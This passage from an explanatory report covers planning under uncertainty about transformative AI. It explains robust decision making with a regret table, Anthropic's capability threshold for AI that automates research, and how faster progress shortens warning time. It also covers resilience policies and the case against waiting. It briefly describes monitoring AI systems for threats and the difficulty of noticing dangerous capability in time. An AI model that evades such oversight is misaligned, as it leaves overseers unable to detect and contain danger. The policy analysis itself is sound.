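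Some planning methods require less agreement about probabilities. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for long-range policy under deep uncertainty, where people can't agree on the right model or the probabilities to put in it. Analysts proceed roughly as follows:

1. List several plans and a wide range of possible futures.
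2. Calculate how each plan performs in each future.
3. Look for the conditions under which a promising plan fails badly.
4. Change the plan to deal with those failures, and test it again.

Planners often measure failure by regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best plan for the same future. Using regret keeps a future that is terrible under every plan from dominating the choice, as it can when planners look only at the worst outcome.

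The foundation can use a simple version of this method if its staff put the chance of early arrival anywhere from 5% to 50%. The table gives each plan's expected value as a share of the best available at that probability:

| Share spent on the early case | If the chance is 5% | If it is 20% | If it is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 80% | 32% |
| 36% | 88% | 100% | 82% |
| 42% | 85% | Over 99% | 86% |
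| 90% | 46% | 82% | 100% |

Spending 42% on the early case guarantees about 85% of the best result anywhere in the range, and no other share guarantees more. Staff who can't agree on a probability could still agree on this plan.

They would still have to agree on the range of probabilities and on how much early work matters. If they allowed every probability from 0% to 100%, the method would lead them to an even split, which guarantees only 71%. Water agencies in the American West have used robust decision making to plan for drought, but they could simulate rivers whose flows people had measured for decades. Nobody has a comparable model of how society would respond to transformative AI, so analysts could test a plan against thousands of simulated futures without including the one that happens.

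### Commitments triggered by what AI can do

Governments and companies can also agree in advance to act when AI reaches a stated capability, whatever the date. Someone who expects that capability in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2050 can both accept the commitment, and the person who expects it later gives up little by signing.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework, has a threshold of this kind for AI that automates research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic meets it if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a year of AI progress as large as two years at the earlier pace. For the second condition, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must seem likely to speed up further if the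 trend continues.

Anthropic's filings for its planned share sale show how hard it is to notice such a change in time. On 26 October 2026 the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

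Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic doubted that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. If the models had, as METR thought plausible, Anthropic took almost four months to say so. At twice the earlier pace, that period would bring as much progress as nearly eight months did before. Four days before Anthropic announced that it had crossed the threshold, Cotra concluded from METR's published report that it had.

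A trigger works only if people can notice it and respond before the danger arrives:

Time available = warning time at the normal pace / speed-up in AI progress

Suppose a company sets a threshold that its AI should reach 12 months before becoming dangerous. The company needs nine months to respond, with three to notice that the AI has reached the threshold, two to decide what to do and four to install safeguards. That is soon enough at the normal pace, but if progress doubles in speed, the AI becomes dangerous after six months and the safeguards come three months late. To have nine months at double speed, the company would have to set the threshold 18 months ahead at the normal pace, but an earlier threshold would produce more false alarms.

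Anthropic's policy partly solves this problem by letting the company act on what it expects. But triggers were attractive because people could respond to observed abilities without agreeing on a forecast. Acting on expectations brings back the dispute about forecasts, and outsiders can't examine Anthropic's. METR couldn't publish forecasts for future models because Anthropic had redacted them, and Zinner notes that the filing omits which models the company has in mind and when it expects them.

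The response to a trigger also has to be strong enough. Anthropic plans to record critical development activity, use AI to look for threats from staff and AI systems, and do more security and alignment research. Its policy also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic did announce that it had met this one, which counts somewhat against that prediction, although honoring a threshold will be harder when it means delaying a profitable model.

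### Resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did. They think governments should concentrate on resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover.

Many of the policies they favor would help whether or not they are right about AI. Governments could require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and independent researchers, build early-warning systems, and help defenders adopt AI, for example so that software developers can find flaws before attackers do. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 0.12% and someone who puts it at 20% could both support all of these.

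They would agree less about the rest of the program. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor more competition and openly released models, so that society doesn't depend on a few companies, though they recognize that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They oppose strict limits on who may build advanced AI because those limits would concentrate power and create single points of failure. Someone who expects superintelligence soon may consider the same limits essential.

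Resilience also does little about harm from which nobody can recover. Suppose resilience policies halve the damage from every recoverable disaster. If recoverable disasters account for 90% of the harm a person expects from AI, the policies remove 45% of that harm. If they account for 10%, the policies remove 5%. The policies may be worth adopting in both cases, but people who choose them to avoid estimating the catastrophic risk still need that estimate to judge whether the policies are enough.

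### When uncertainty becomes a reason to wait

A wide distribution can give officials an excuse to do nothing. If transformative AI might be decades away, a minister can call for more research and leave the problem to a successor. Ord replies that the uncertainty will probably last until the events are upon us, when only blunt, hurried responses will remain. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) makes a similar argument about timing and estimates about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone.

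The foundation can still reasonably delay some spending. If transformative AI hasn't arrived in five years, it will know more about the late case and can spend the money it has saved. But it can't delay preparing for the early case, or starting work for the late case that takes a decade to mature. In Ord's volcano example, a town needs an evacuation plan now in case the volcano erupts within a year, and should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case the eruption is ten years away.

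Mowshowitz rejects any plan that assumes the decisive events will come after 2027, and any plan that has no fallback if they do. He says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027, so he wants more time. Ord wants a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until society decided to lift it, rather than a pause that ends automatically.

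Governments that limited AI development would be changing when transformative AI is likely to arrive, as well as preparing for it. But an international limit needs negotiators, inspectors and ways to verify that each side is complying, all of which take years to develop. A government that wants this option in 2030 has to start work before knowing whether it will be needed.
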